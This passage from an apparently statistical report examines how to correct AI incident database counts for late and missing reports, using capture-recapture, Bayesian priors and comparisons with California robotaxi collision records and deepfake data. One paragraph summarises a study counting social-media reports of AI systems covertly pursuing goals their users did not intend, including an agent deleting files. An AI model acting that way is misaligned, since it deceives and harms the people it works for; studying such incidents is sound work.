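Their correction covers only the latest six months. They describe this window as the 95th percentile of the observed delays, but the 95th percentile of the fitted distribution is about 1,200 days, or 3.3 years. If they used the fitted curve inside the window, the correction would multiply the count for a six-month-old month by 1.22 but leave the count for a slightly older month unchanged. Incidents would then appear to rise at the edge of the window even if the true rate were constant.

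The mean delay can help show which figure is more plausible. The observed mean is 170 days, excluding delays of more than five years. If 95% of delays were under six months, the other 5% could contribute at most 91 days to the mean, even if they all took the full five years. The delays under six months would then have to average at least 83 days, which is hard to reconcile with a median of 17. The fitted distribution, cut off at five years, has a mean of about 110 days, which is also too low. The real delays therefore seem to have at least as long a tail as the fitted curve, and six months is probably too short a window.

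Some of that tail may come from follow-up coverage, such as a news story about a trial years after the crash. If the fit includes the dates of later articles, it overstates the delay to first publication, which is the delay that matters for counting incidents.

The short window has little effect on the total because the series is so sparse. At 0.59 incidents a month, the fitted curve implies only about one more missing incident among those between six months and two years old. The count for the newest month is more sensitive. The curve implies that 45% of incidents from a month that has just ended have been published, so the correction would multiply that month's count by 2.2.

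That multiplier is right only if the analyst downloads the data as the month ends. The paper describes the AIID as it stood on 13 October 2025, but the car series stops in February 2025. If the car data came from the October copy, February's incidents would have had about eight months to appear. The fitted curve then gives a multiplier of 1.2, so a correction that treated February as the current month would be nearly twice as large as it should be. This matters because the "Rapid Expansion" label for that month depends on a corrected count of only four incidents.

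The press reports deepfakes much faster. For incidents after 2021, Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day and a mean of 17 days, with 97.7% of incidents reported within four months. These figures are consistent with a log-normal distribution, which puts 97.8% of delays under four months when given that median and mean. The distribution also implies that the press has already reported about 84% of incidents from a month that has just ended, so that month's count needs a multiplier of only 1.2. A multiplier close to the researchers' upper limit of five would be far too large for delays this short.

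The observed delays are still likely to be too short because of right truncation. In the paper, deepfake incidents average 13.2 a month from February to September 2025, or about 106 of the 296 in the series. No incident from those eight months could show a delay of much more than eight months by October. The 97.7% figure comes directly from the observed delays, so it needs the reverse-time correction before an analyst uses it for a nowcast.

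Incidents that are published quickly can also enter the AIID late. In the summer 2026 round-up, Atherton lists 27 scams and related frauds, mostly involving deepfakes or cloned voices. Of the 26 with a date, 11 happened that quarter. Atherton's spring list includes a fake endorsement by the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from December 2023. If the press or a fact-checker reported it as quickly as most deepfakes, nearly all of the delay of more than two years was editorial.

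An analyst who used the publication delay to correct AIID deepfake counts would treat the count from four months ago as 98% complete. In the quarterly table, which covers all kinds of incident, counts for incidents three to six months old are only about 75% complete, even assuming no reports arrive after three quarters.

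## Correcting for incidents that are never recorded

The chain-ladder nowcast estimated that about 110 incidents from May to July 2026 will eventually be recorded. To estimate how many happened, an analyst also has to divide by the recording probability, p(t). If the AI Incident Database (AIID) records half of all incidents, about 220 happened, and if it records a quarter, about 440 did. The analyst cannot tell from the incident dates which figure is closer, so every correction needs outside information about p(t).

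### Weighting and thinning

If p(t) is known, the simplest correction is inverse weighting, which counts each recorded incident as 1/p(tᵢ) incidents. The kernel estimate of the occurrence rate is then

λ̂(t) = (1/h) Σᵢ K((t − tᵢ)/h) / p(tᵢ)

The alternative is to thin the record further, so that every incident that happens has the same probability c of being included, whatever its date. To do this, the analyst keeps each recorded incident with probability c/p(tᵢ). The thinned record then has the rate cλ(t), which has the same relative changes over time as λ(t). Because c/p(t) is a probability, c cannot exceed the lowest value of p.

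Suppose the expected number of incidents is 100 and each has probability p = 0.4 of being recorded. The database records 40 on average, with a variance of 40. Weighting each record by 1/p = 2.5 gives an average estimate of 100, with a variance of 40 × 2.5², or 250. Thinning to c = 0.2 leaves 20 records on average. Multiplying that count by 5 also gives an average estimate of 100, but the variance is 20 × 5², or 500. The standard deviations of the two estimates are about 16 and 22, compared with 10 for a database that records everything.

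Weighting is more precise because it uses every record, but the weighted counts are no longer Poisson. In this example their variance is 2.5 times their mean, so a dispersion check would wrongly indicate that incidents come in batches. Thinning leaves a Poisson process, so all the usual checks still work. In the earlier example, incidents happened at a constant 20 a month while p doubled from 0.2 to 0.4 over two years, and the database held about 138 of them. Thinning the records so that p stays at 0.2 removes about 42 and leaves 96, at a constant rate of 4 a month.

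Thinning discards many records if p was very low for even a short time. If p fell to 0.05 for one month, c could be no higher than 0.05, and the analyst would discard at least seven in eight records from months when p was 0.4. Treating such a month as an outage is better. In a spline model, the analyst can add log p to the offset instead of thinning, which keeps every record and leaves the counts Poisson.

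If the assumed recording probability p is always twice the true value, the estimated number of incidents is half the true number, but its growth rate is correct.

### A complete register of one kind of incident

The most direct way to measure p is to find a list of every incident of some kind and count how many are in the database. Mengesha and colleagues place authoritative sources, such as vehicle crash filings and platforms' transparency reports, in the top of their four tiers of evidence.

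Suppose a register lists 50 robotaxi crashes in a year and the AIID has records of 20 of them. The estimate of p, the probability that the AIID records a crash, is 40%, with a 95% range of about 26% to 54%, so each recorded crash represents about 1.9 to 3.8 crashes. If the AIID had 30 of 50 crashes the following year, the rise in p from 40% to 60% would be only just distinguishable from chance. The analyst has to match the crashes one by one, because dividing the AIID's total by the register's would include events outside the register's scope, such as a robotaxi blocking an ambulance.

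A register can be incomplete even when the law requires reporting. International aviation rules require states to investigate accidents and publish the final reports, but an industry review of 269 commercial accidents from 2018 to 2023 found that only 57% had a published final report (cited in Kolomiiets, 2026, *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus*).

The register can still provide a good estimate of p if it misses crashes at random, because the AIID's share of the crashes in the register would then be about the same as its share of all crashes. The estimate is too high if both lists miss the same crashes, for instance because both depend on the company noticing them.

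Most kinds of AI incident have no such register, and company filings are a poor substitute. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the filings that companies make to the US securities regulator. Companies had reported only 33 of 1,901 incidents themselves, even though these filings are mandatory and public, and companies can be liable for misstatements in them. The rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a single incident rarely matters to investors in a company the size of Alphabet.

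An estimate of p for robotaxi crashes does not apply to discriminatory hiring software. An estimate of how much p changed may apply better, if the change came from something that affects both kinds of incident equally, such as an editor working longer hours.

### Overlap between two databases

An analyst can use the overlap between two incomplete lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents both lists missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. Political conflict researchers Cullen Hendrix and Idean Salehyan proposed using it for under-reported conflict events, as described in the Strauss Center's *No News Is Good News*.

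Suppose that databases A and B cover the same kind of incident.

| | Year one | Year two | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in A | 120 | 200 | +67% |
| Incidents in B | 90 | 100 | +11% |
| Incidents in both | 45 | 70 | +56% |
| Share of B's incidents that are also in A | 50% | 70% | |
| Estimated total | 240 | 286 | +19% |

In year one, A has half of B's incidents. If B's incidents are typical, A has half of all incidents, so the total is 120/0.5, or 240. With n_A and n_B incidents in the two databases and m in both, the formula is

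N̂ = n_A n_B / m

In year two, the share of B's incidents that A also records rises to 70%, so most of A's growth comes from better recording. The estimated total grows by 19%, with a 95% interval from −2% to 44%, so that growth could be due to chance.

Capture–recapture is a form of inverse weighting that estimates the recording probability p from the overlap between databases, according to slides from the National Academies. In year one, A misses 50% of incidents and B misses 62.5%. If these misses are independent, the chance that both databases miss a given incident is 0.5 × 0.625, or 31.25%, so the chance that at least one records it is 68.75%. Together they hold 165 different incidents, which again gives an estimated total of 165/0.6875 = 240.

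The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which uses the method to estimate undocumented killings, lists two standard assumptions in a note on homicides (HRDAG, 2015). The first is that appearing on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of appearing on the other. The second is that all incidents have the same chance of appearing on a given list.

The estimated total can be far too low when some incidents are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose there are 100 prominent incidents, which each database has an 80% chance of recording, and 200 obscure ones, which each has a 10% chance of recording. Each database then contains about 100 incidents, and about 66 appear in both. The formula gives 152, about half the true total of 300, because prominent incidents make up most of each list and nearly all of the overlap.

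Matching errors usually have the opposite effect. If the analyst overlooked five of the 45 shared incidents in year one, the estimate would rise from 240 to 270.

### Shared news sources

The main AI incident databases are not independent. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository both rely mainly on news and trade media, and Paeth and colleagues note that the OECD's monitor (AIM) and AIAAIC index similar public reports by different methods. An incident is therefore likely to enter all three if it is widely covered and none if no journalist covers it. As a result, the databases overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimated total is too low.

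If the dependence between the databases were constant, the trend would still be correct, but a change in dependence can create a false trend. Suppose 300 incidents happen every year and A and B each record 120 of them. If the databases were independent, they would share 48. In year one, both rely on the same English-language outlets and share 80, so the estimate is 180. In year two, B's editors spend more time on local news in other languages, and the overlap falls to 60. The estimate rises by a third to 240, although the number of incidents and the size of both databases have not changed.

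Allmendinger and colleagues pooled the three databases, but their totals are not enough for a capture–recapture estimate. The pool has 9,001 incidents, of which 2,872 come from the AIID and AIAAIC and 6,129 come only from AIM. The 1,901 incidents in the paper's title are only those linked to companies with securities filings both before and after the incident. This subset is not representative of the pool, since misuse by malicious actors accounts for only 8% of the subset but 43% of the pool.

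We don't know how many of the 2,872 incidents were also in AIM, because Allmendinger and colleagues merged the duplicates before counting. If 1,000 were in both, AIM had 7,129 incidents in all, and the formula gives a total of about 20,500. If 2,000 were in both, the total is about 11,700.

An analyst could try to count the matches in the researchers' released data, but the matching was designed to remove duplicates. It first joins records that share an AIID identifier or a link to the same article. It then compares records with similar text dated within 45 days of each other, and keeps them separate if the match is uncertain. AIM dates incidents by news report, and where the study had both the date the harm began and the date of the record, the typical gap was 117 days. The matching could therefore miss pairs that cite different articles, which would make the estimated total too high. Shared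 news sources make it too low, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

The problem is worse when one database copies another. Kolomiiets combined aviation accident records from 128 sources and planned to use two independent global compilations to estimate how many accidents were missing from every list. This failed because the combined database already contained both compilations. More complex models can allow for some dependence between separate lists, but Kolomiiets points out that they cannot make a list independent of a database that contains it.

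### Several lists within one database

A database that records the source of each report can supply several lists by itself. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, took their lists from a United Nations database of migrant deaths by sorting the sources for each incident into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and the media.

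The model divides incidents into hidden classes, each with its own typical death toll and its own chance of a report from each group of sources. Sources are independent within a class, but not overall. For example, if one class consists of large shipwrecks that every source reports and another of small boats that hardly any source reports, the sources' lists overlap more than independent lists would. The mix of classes can change every half-year, which matters because the database's reporting sources and staffing also changed. Until 2017, its staff relied mainly on reports from the media and Italian ports. The database then added more charities, an office in Libya and a more dedicated team.

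The database recorded 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. The model's estimate of the true number was 2,170 to 2,952, so the database had recorded 53% to 72% of them. The media were a source for only 30% of the recorded incidents, so a database that relied on news alone, as most AI incident databases do, would probably have missed most of them.

One weakness of this method is that a source may have reported an incident without being listed for it in the database. If an incident reached the database through a UN agency, the database's staff may not have looked for a newspaper report as well. Missing labels like this make the recorded overlap between sources too small and the estimated total too high. If no source ever reports a certain kind of incident, the recorded incidents contain no information about how many there were.

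AIID records have about five reports each, so an analyst could sort them into news, court documents, company statements and fact-checks. But editors probably find many of the lawsuits and company statements through the news, and they have little reason to look for a fact-check once a newspaper has confirmed the incident.

### Measures of effort and attention

If p is proportional to some measure of recording effort, the analyst can add the logarithm of that measure to the offset. Common candidates are submissions to the database, the volume of AI news and the number of people searching for AI topics online. The adjusted curve shows recorded incidents per unit of effort, which follows the trend in λ but not its level.

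All three depend on the number of incidents and also affect how many get recorded. Anyone can submit a report to the AIID or AIAAIC, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), so a year with more AI harm will tend to bring more submissions. Suppose that incidents double, p stays the same and people submit 60% more reports in response. Recorded incidents double, but recorded incidents per submission rise by only 25%, so the adjustment removes most of a real increase. If submissions had also doubled, the adjusted curve would be flat.

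Estimating the effect of attention in a regression does not solve this problem. If news coverage rises in the months with the most incidents, the regression will attribute some of the extra incidents to the coverage, even if the incidents caused the coverage.

The relationship can also change over time, as it has in aviation. Kolomiiets cites a study of American commercial aviation in which accidents helped predict later voluntary safety reports, which suggests that people report more after an accident. Another study found that news attention per fatal accident rose between 1996 and 2017 even as accidents became rarer. An analyst who treated each news story as a fixed amount of recording effort would therefore have misjudged how p was changing.

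It is safer to measure effort by quantities set in advance, such as an editor's contracted hours, the number of outlets in a news feed or the number of languages that editors search. If only news volume is available, the analyst can at least leave out stories about incidents, although the adjustment may still remove growth in exposure.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched posts on X for cases of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not intend, or showing related behaviour. Software selected posts that contained certain keywords and a screenshot or link showing the conversation with the AI system, then scored the evidence in each post and removed duplicates. From more than 183,000 transcripts, it found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The number of incidents found each month rose 4.9-fold from the first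 month to the last, while attention, measured by posts discussing scheming, rose only 1.7-fold.

Dividing the 4.9-fold rise in recorded incidents by the 1.7-fold rise in posts leaves a 2.9-fold increase. Posting volume could explain the entire rise only if recorded incidents grew with the cube of the number of posts, since 1.7³ is 4.9. That seems unlikely, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that something besides general interest in the topic increased.

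However, the 2.9 is not a corrected growth rate. It may be too low, because a user who posts about an AI agent deleting files probably adds to both counts. It may also be too high, because p can rise without more discussion of scheming, for example if users become more likely to attach the screenshots that the search requires. Even a correct figure would include growth in the use of AI agents, so it would not show that each agent had become more likely to misbehave.

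### Incidents too severe to miss

Seismologists have a similar problem with small earthquakes, which their instruments often miss. They find the lowest magnitude at which a network detects nearly every earthquake and calculate rates only from those above it. Networks detect smaller earthquakes as they improve, so a comparison over many decades has to use the threshold for the oldest part of the catalogue.

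For AI incidents, an analyst could count only deaths or financial losses above a fixed amount. If p is close to one for these incidents throughout the period, their recorded rate needs no correction. But the sample would be smaller. If 5% of the AIID's 362 incidents in 2025 met this criterion, 18 would remain. A rise to 27 the following year would be 1.3 standard deviations, too little to rule out chance.

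Even fatal incidents can go unrecorded. Zens and Sigman found that more severe incidents were more likely to be reported on average, but their estimates still imply around ten deaths per missed incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded one. Deaths involving AI are probably even more likely to go unrecorded, because someone also has to recognise the system's part in them. That part is obvious in a fatal robotaxi crash, but after a suicide, the family may never find out that the person had been talking to a chatbot.

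Seismologists can test their threshold because the number of earthquakes normally rises about tenfold for each one-point drop in magnitude. If the catalogue lists fewer small earthquakes than this pattern predicts, it is incomplete at those magnitudes. AI incidents have no comparable rule, but late entries provide a partial check. If editors keep finding old incidents above the threshold, p was not close to one when those incidents happened.

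The threshold must not depend on publicity. If editors rate an incident as severe partly because it received heavy coverage, more incidents will meet the threshold as press attention grows. The result applies only to severe incidents. If carmakers prevent fatal crashes before minor ones, the rate of fatal crashes will fall sooner than the overall rate.

### Prior information about p

A Bayesian model can combine weak evidence about p with the counts. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*, by Oliver Stoner, Theo Economou and Gabriela Drummond, builds on the Poisson–logistic model that Winkelmann and Zimmermann published in 1993. Let y be the true number of incidents in some period and z the number recorded:

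y ~ Poisson(λ)  with  log λ = α₀ + α₁x

z ~ Binomial(y, p)  with  log[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁w

Here the variable x affects how many incidents happen, and w affects only whether they are recorded. The logistic form keeps p between zero and one. By the thinning theorem, z is Poisson with mean pλ, so the data cannot determine the intercepts α₀ and β₀ separately. The analyst has to supply a prior distribution for one of them, usually β₀, which sets the typical recording probability.

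Stoner and colleagues applied the model to tuberculosis in 557 regions of Brazil. The World Health Organization had estimated that Brazil detected 91%, 84% and 87% of cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. The researchers used these estimates and their uncertainty to choose a normal prior for β₀, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logistic scale. This puts p between about 77% and 94%.

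The researchers then increased the standard deviation to 0.6, which widens the range to 70–96%. They did this because simulations had shown that a narrow prior in the wrong place makes the intervals for the true counts misleading. When the prior was only moderately wrong, the model's estimate of p moved towards the true value. But the simulation had 100 locations with different conditions, and a single series of AI incidents would provide much less information.

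The model described regional differences in recording using the share of patients who began treatment within a day, an indicator of how well the local health service worked. Cases in regions where this share was below 10% were about two-thirds as likely to be reported as cases in regions where it was above 90%. Nationwide, tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year.

The analyst also has to decide whether each variable belongs in the equation for λ or the equation for p. If the number of chatbot users enters only the equation for p, the model will attribute the additional recorded incidents caused by growth in AI use to better recording, and will underestimate the growth in incidents.

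In the simulations, knowing that some counts were complete reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did. A full register of robotaxi crashes could provide complete counts for one part of a model that covers several kinds of incident, but it would improve the estimates for the other kinds only if they shared some parameters with the crashes.

The same approach can handle late and missing reports together. *Multivariate Hierarchical Frameworks for Modelling Delayed Reporting in Count Data* (2019) adds a reporting rate to a model of delays, and the combined model again needs at least one informative prior. For AI incidents, the expected number of records visible at time T from incidents at time t would be proportional to λ(t) × p(t) × G(T − t), where G(T − t) is the share of eventual records that have arrived by time T.

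### Carrying the uncertainty into the rate

Suppose an analyst believes the AIID's recording probability in 2025 was probably between 10% and 50%, with 25% as the best guess. The analyst can express this as a normal prior on the log-odds scale with a mean of −1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.56. Dividing the 362 recorded incidents by this probability gives a best estimate of about 1,450 incidents and a 95% range from about 720 to 3,600, which Poisson variation hardly widens.

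To estimate the trend, the analyst needs a prior for how much p changed as well as a prior for its level. If the model holds p constant, the corrected total grows by 55% from 2024 to 2025, just as the recorded total does, and the uncertainty about the level of p cancels out. The growth estimate then looks precise only because the model assumes that recording did not change.

Mengesha and colleagues give an uncertain quantity a log-normal distribution whose 95% range runs from the median divided by an uncertainty factor, u, to the median multiplied by u. When they simulate harm, they exclude values below the recorded number, since the true number cannot be lower.

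We can use the same factor for the change in p. Suppose that the best guess is no change, with u = 1.5. Poisson variation in the AIID totals has a factor of about 1.18. For independent errors, the squares of the logarithms add up:

(log u)² = (log 1.5)² + (log 1.18)²

The combined uncertainty factor is 1.55, which happens to equal the growth factor for recorded incidents. Dividing and multiplying the recorded growth by the uncertainty factor gives a 95% range for the true growth of 1.0 to 2.4, compared with 1.3 to 1.8 from the Poisson interval alone. Allowing for a moderate change in recording therefore makes it just about plausible that the true number of incidents did not grow.

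### Testing a correction on hidden records

An analyst can test a correction for unrecorded incidents by hiding some recorded ones and checking whether the method recovers them. This helps because the true number of missed incidents is unknown. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) uses this approach. The researchers relabelled 25%, 50% or 75% of confirmed collisions with animals as ordinary crashes, then compared the estimated undercount with the known one. They also checked how many of the individual hidden collisions their model could find.

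How demanding the test is depends on which records the analyst hides. If the analyst deletes a random half of database A's records from year one of the earlier example, A's total and the overlap both fall by half, so the estimate is 60 × 90/22.5, which is still 240. Capture–recapture passes this test automatically, even when the original estimate is badly wrong. If the analyst instead deletes a random half of all incidents from both databases, the estimate falls to 120, because the method cannot detect incidents that neither database could have included.

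A more realistic test is to hide a whole group of incidents, such as all those reported only by non-English media, and check whether a correction based on submissions or search interest recovers roughly the right number. If it does not, it is unlikely to work for similar incidents that are missing from the real record.

### Publishing a range of curves

Sometimes the evidence gives only a lower and an upper bound for p. Dividing the recorded rate at each date by these bounds gives the highest and lowest possible occurrence rates. If p was between 20% and 40% in both years, the AIID totals imply between 583 and 1,165 incidents in 2024 and between 905 and 1,810 in 2025. Although the range is higher in 2025, the true number of incidents could have fallen from near 1,165 to near 905 if p rose from about 20% to about 40%.

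It is clearer to draw several complete curves, each with a stated assumption about p. For the two annual totals, the results look like this:

| Assumption about p | Incidents in 2024 | Incidents in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% in both years | 777 | 1,207 | +55% |
| Rises from 25% to 30% | 932 | 1,207 | +29% |
| Rises from 20% to 40% | 1,165 | 905 | −22% |
| Falls from 40% to 20% | 583 | 1,810 | +211% |

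The last two rows are extreme cases, since they require p to double or halve within a year. Limiting how fast p can change often narrows the range of possible trends more than tightening the bounds on p itself. If p changed by no more than a factor of 1.2 in either direction, incidents grew by between 29% and 86%, whatever the level of p. The recording log can help justify such a limit, or show that it should be looser for a year with new staff or a major search.

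Each corrected curve also needs its own band for Poisson variation, and the recorded curve should appear beside the corrected ones so that readers can see how much of the result comes from the correction. Zens and Sigman similarly show results for all twelve combinations of four ways to divide up time and three ways to group the sources, not just the one they prefer.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100. If the probability that a kind of incident is recorded could be anywhere from 0.5% to 80%, the analyst should publish the recorded count as a lower bound and omit the corrected curve.

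## Tests on self-driving cars and deepfakes

Collisions involving self-driving cars in California are among the few AI incidents with an official register. Companies that test the cars on public roads must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days about any collision that causes damage, injury or death. Abraham and colleagues used these reports to test whether the AI Incident Database (AIID) follows this mandatory record. They then applied similar methods to deepfakes, which have no such record.

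### The database against the Californian record

The comparison covers monthly counts of AIID incidents and DMV collisions from January 2019 to February 2025. The counts ranged from 0 to 4 for AIID incidents and from 0 to 22 for DMV collisions. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123.

The researchers also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID two months behind, and they suggested that slow media reporting caused the lag. But both series appear to use the date of the event, so slow reporting should not create a lag between them. Two unrelated series of this length would typically have a highest correlation of about 0.2 across 13 shifts.

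The paper also counts 85 months from January 2019 to February 2025, but that period has 74. Counting 85 months would extend the comparison to January 2026. The paper's total of 793 official reports fits the longer period, since the list published by California DMV (2026) has about 670 collisions from January 2019 to February 2025 and about 790 by the end of 2025. The AIID car series stops in February 2025. If the researchers filled the other 11 months with zeros, a correlation of about 0.18 would have fallen to about 0.12.

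They then sorted the months of each series into six phases, such as "Rapid Expansion". The phases from the two sources matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.062. However, any month without incidents is automatically "No Evidenced Occurrence". That phase covered 54% of the AIID's months and none of the DMV's, so those months could not match. Even if all the others had matched, kappa would have been only 0.40.

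The last test used PELT, an algorithm that divides a series into segments with different average levels and penalizes each extra segment. It found five changes in the DMV series, in April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found three in the AIID series, in February 2021, October 2022 and November 2024, so only two of the five DMV changes also appeared in the AIID series.

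Each of these dates is a multiple of five months after January 2019, so the software probably considered only every fifth month, which is a common default setting. This makes the dates imprecise and makes matches by chance more likely. If the AIID's three changes had fallen at random among the 16 available months, at least two would have matched official changes about one time in five.

### How high the correlation could have been

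A database that records only a few collisions cannot follow the official count closely, even if it selects them fairly. Let the official monthly counts have mean m and variance σ², and suppose that the AIID records each collision independently with probability p. The covariance between the two monthly counts is then pσ². The variance of the AIID count is

p²σ² + p(1 − p)m

The first term comes from real changes in the number of collisions, and the second from chance in which ones the AIID records. Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the expected correlation:

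r = √p σ / √(pσ² + (1 − p)m)

The DMV's list averaged 9.0 collisions a month from January 2019 to February 2025, with a variance of 22.8. The best period for estimating p is December 2020 to November 2024, when the AIID had 39 incidents, about 8% as many as the 491 collisions on the DMV's list. With these values, the formula gives a correlation of only 0.42 between monthly counts in a random 8% sample of the official collisions and those in the full list.

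The observed correlation of 0.123 is even lower. Over 74 months, its 95% interval is about −0.11 to 0.34, so sparsity explains part of the gap between 0.123 and a perfect correlation, but probably not all.

The two sources also cover different events. The AIID incidents include Teslas under human supervision, cars in other states, and a case in which the navigation app Waze directed drivers towards wildfires. The DMV list covers only Californian collisions, most of them too minor for the news. In *Collision patterns and reporting blind spots in 970 California autonomous vehicle crash reports*, Alam, Zhang and colleagues found that 27% of the reported crashes were rear-end collisions involving a stopped self-driving car.

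If half the AIID's incidents fell outside the DMV's scope and were unrelated to its collisions, p would be 4% and the expected correlation would fall to 0.22, which is well within the interval for the observed value. The comparison therefore cannot show whether the AIID samples Californian collisions fairly but also includes other events, or does not follow those collisions at all. Detecting a correlation of 0.22 with 80% probability would take about 13 years of monthly data.

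Yearly totals would be better to compare, because real changes from month to month add up while chance variation partly cancels out. If p is 8%, their expected correlation would be about 0.7, but the period contains only six full years.

The test shows that monthly AIID counts are a poor substitute for official ones. They give almost no information about whether collisions rose from one month to the next. The test does not show that the AIID gets the trend over several years wrong.

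### The Cruise suspension

The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Its collisions in official records fell from between six and eight a month to near zero. Yet the AIID's average monthly count for all self-driving cars was 0.37 standard deviations higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. Abraham and colleagues attribute the rise to media coverage.

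The AIID's monthly count has a standard deviation of 0.87, so the increase amounts to about two incidents over six months and was not statistically significant. The fall to near zero applies only to Cruise. For all companies together, the DMV's list has 8 collisions in October 2023, 4 in November, none in December and 11 in January 2024.

Official collisions did fall over a longer period, from 88 in the six months before October to 36 in the six months after. A random 8% sample of them would have fallen from about seven incidents to three. The AIID's count instead rose by about two, which differs from the expected change by about six incidents, or nearly two standard deviations. This is weak evidence that p rose after the scandal, as one would expect if a famous case leads reporters to look for others.

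The suspension also explains less of the official decline than the paper suggests. Cruise had seven collisions on the list in June 2023 but only three in September and two in October. It expanded its commercial service in August, and companies had to report only collisions that happened during testing. Some of the decline may therefore have come from fewer of Cruise's collisions having to be reported.

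### Gaps in the official record

The DMV's list has no Cruise collision for 2 October 2023, the day the pedestrian was hit. Its only Cruise entries that month are for 6 and 27 October. The crash that led to the suspension is therefore missing from the record that Abraham and colleagues use as the closest available approximation of the truth.

The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, found similar gaps for Waymo, the city's largest robotaxi company. Waymo filed a DMV report for running over a vacuum cleaner, but not for a six-car crash in January 2025 that killed a man and his dog, or for a collision the following month that injured a cyclist. A spokesperson said that the reporting requirement covers only testing and that most of Waymo's driving in California is commercial. A bill in the California Legislature, AB 3061, would have required reports for both testing and commercial service.

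The fatal crash made the news, so a database built from press reports could include serious incidents that the DMV's official list lacks. Treating the DMV's list as a second incomplete source is therefore safer than treating it as a complete register.

The official series has also changed since the study. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) extended collision reporting to commercial service from 28 April 2026 and aligned it with the federal crash-reporting order. A comparison that continues past that date needs to allow for a step change in the official series.

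### Incidents per mile

California also requires companies to report how far their test cars drive, which gives a measure of exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million miles in autonomous mode. The AIID lists 39 incidents in that period, or 1.67 per million miles, with a 95% Poisson interval of about 1.2 to 2.3.

The rate fell by an estimated 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, but the trend was not significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 0.065 to a rise of 0.019 a month. Over four years, that range includes both a fall to nearly zero and a rise of about half. Abraham and colleagues nevertheless suggest that growth in driving, not greater risk, explains the number of incidents. The data are consistent with this explanation but too sparse to establish it.

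The straight line fitted to the monthly rates gives a month with few miles as much influence as a month with many. A Poisson regression with log miles as an offset would give more weight to the months with more driving.

The DMV's collisions show a less noisy trend. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024) gives the mileage for the third year in the table and the increase from the second, so the second year's mileage can be calculated. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives the fourth year's mileage, and subtracting these three years from the total gives the first.

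| December to November | Official collisions | Test miles (millions) | Collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 109 | 4.1 | 27 |
| 2021–22 | 151 | 5.8 | 26 |
| 2022–23 | 143 | 9.1 | 16 |
| 2023–24 | 88 | 4.5 | 20 |

The official rate fell by 36% between the first two years and the last two. The straight line fitted to the AIID's rate implies a 28% fall between the same periods. The trend in the AIID may therefore be about right, although its data alone could not have shown this. The interval is so wide that the agreement could also be due to chance.

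Both rates divide by test mileage in California, but the AIID's incidents also come from commercial service and other states. The rate of 1.67 is therefore too high for the cars it is meant to describe. Commercial driving grew after 2023, so leaving it out probably also hides some of the decline in the rate. Test mileage is a poor measure of how many self-driving cars were on the road because it halved in 2023–24 and then returned to more than 9 million miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* (2026).

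Abraham and colleagues call their figure comparable to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States, but they warn that the two rates count different things. The official count for the same test miles was 21 collisions per million, ten times the human figure, but it includes scrapes that few human drivers would report to the police. Even police records are hard to compare with each other, because Californian police under-record crashes that only damage property, as Waymo (2025) points out in the notes to its own safety data.

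### Deepfakes and the break in March 2022

Deepfakes have no official incident count and no equivalent of mileage. The AIID lists 296 deepfake incidents, and the monthly rate rises from about 0.2 before mid-2020 to 13.2 from February 2025, with a surge in 2023. Abraham and colleagues concluded that the underlying risk had shifted to a permanently higher level in March 2022, before the raw counts showed the change.

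They used two substitutes for missing data. For exposure, they took stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can mark projects they like. They added up the stars of eight programs for faking faces or voices and let each star lose half its weight every 24 months. For media attention, they used worldwide Google searches for "deepfake". The expected number of incidents, m, in month t was then

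log m = a + b₁t + b₂t² + b₃ × search interest + log exposure

The difference between the logarithms of the actual and expected counts was their measure of "excess risk", which they divided into segments with PELT.

GitHub stars mainly measure interest among programmers. A fraudster can make a thousand fake adverts with one copy of a program, or use a commercial service that isn't on GitHub. News about deepfakes also leads people to look up the tools and star them, so the exposure measure partly reflects media attention.

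The researchers also rescaled the exposure index to run from 10 to 100. An offset depends on ratios, so this limits the growth in exposure to tenfold, regardless of how much the number of stars changed. Recorded incidents grew about 66-fold. If real exposure grew more than tenfold, the time trend and search interest have to account for the excess.

The effect of search interest is also uncertain. A one-standard-deviation rise in search interest was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 4.2 (p = 0.121). People also search more after incidents, such as the fake images of Taylor Swift in January 2024, so adjusting for search interest can remove real harm from the estimate. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that no such adjustment can fully separate growing harm from closer attention during a boom in AI news.

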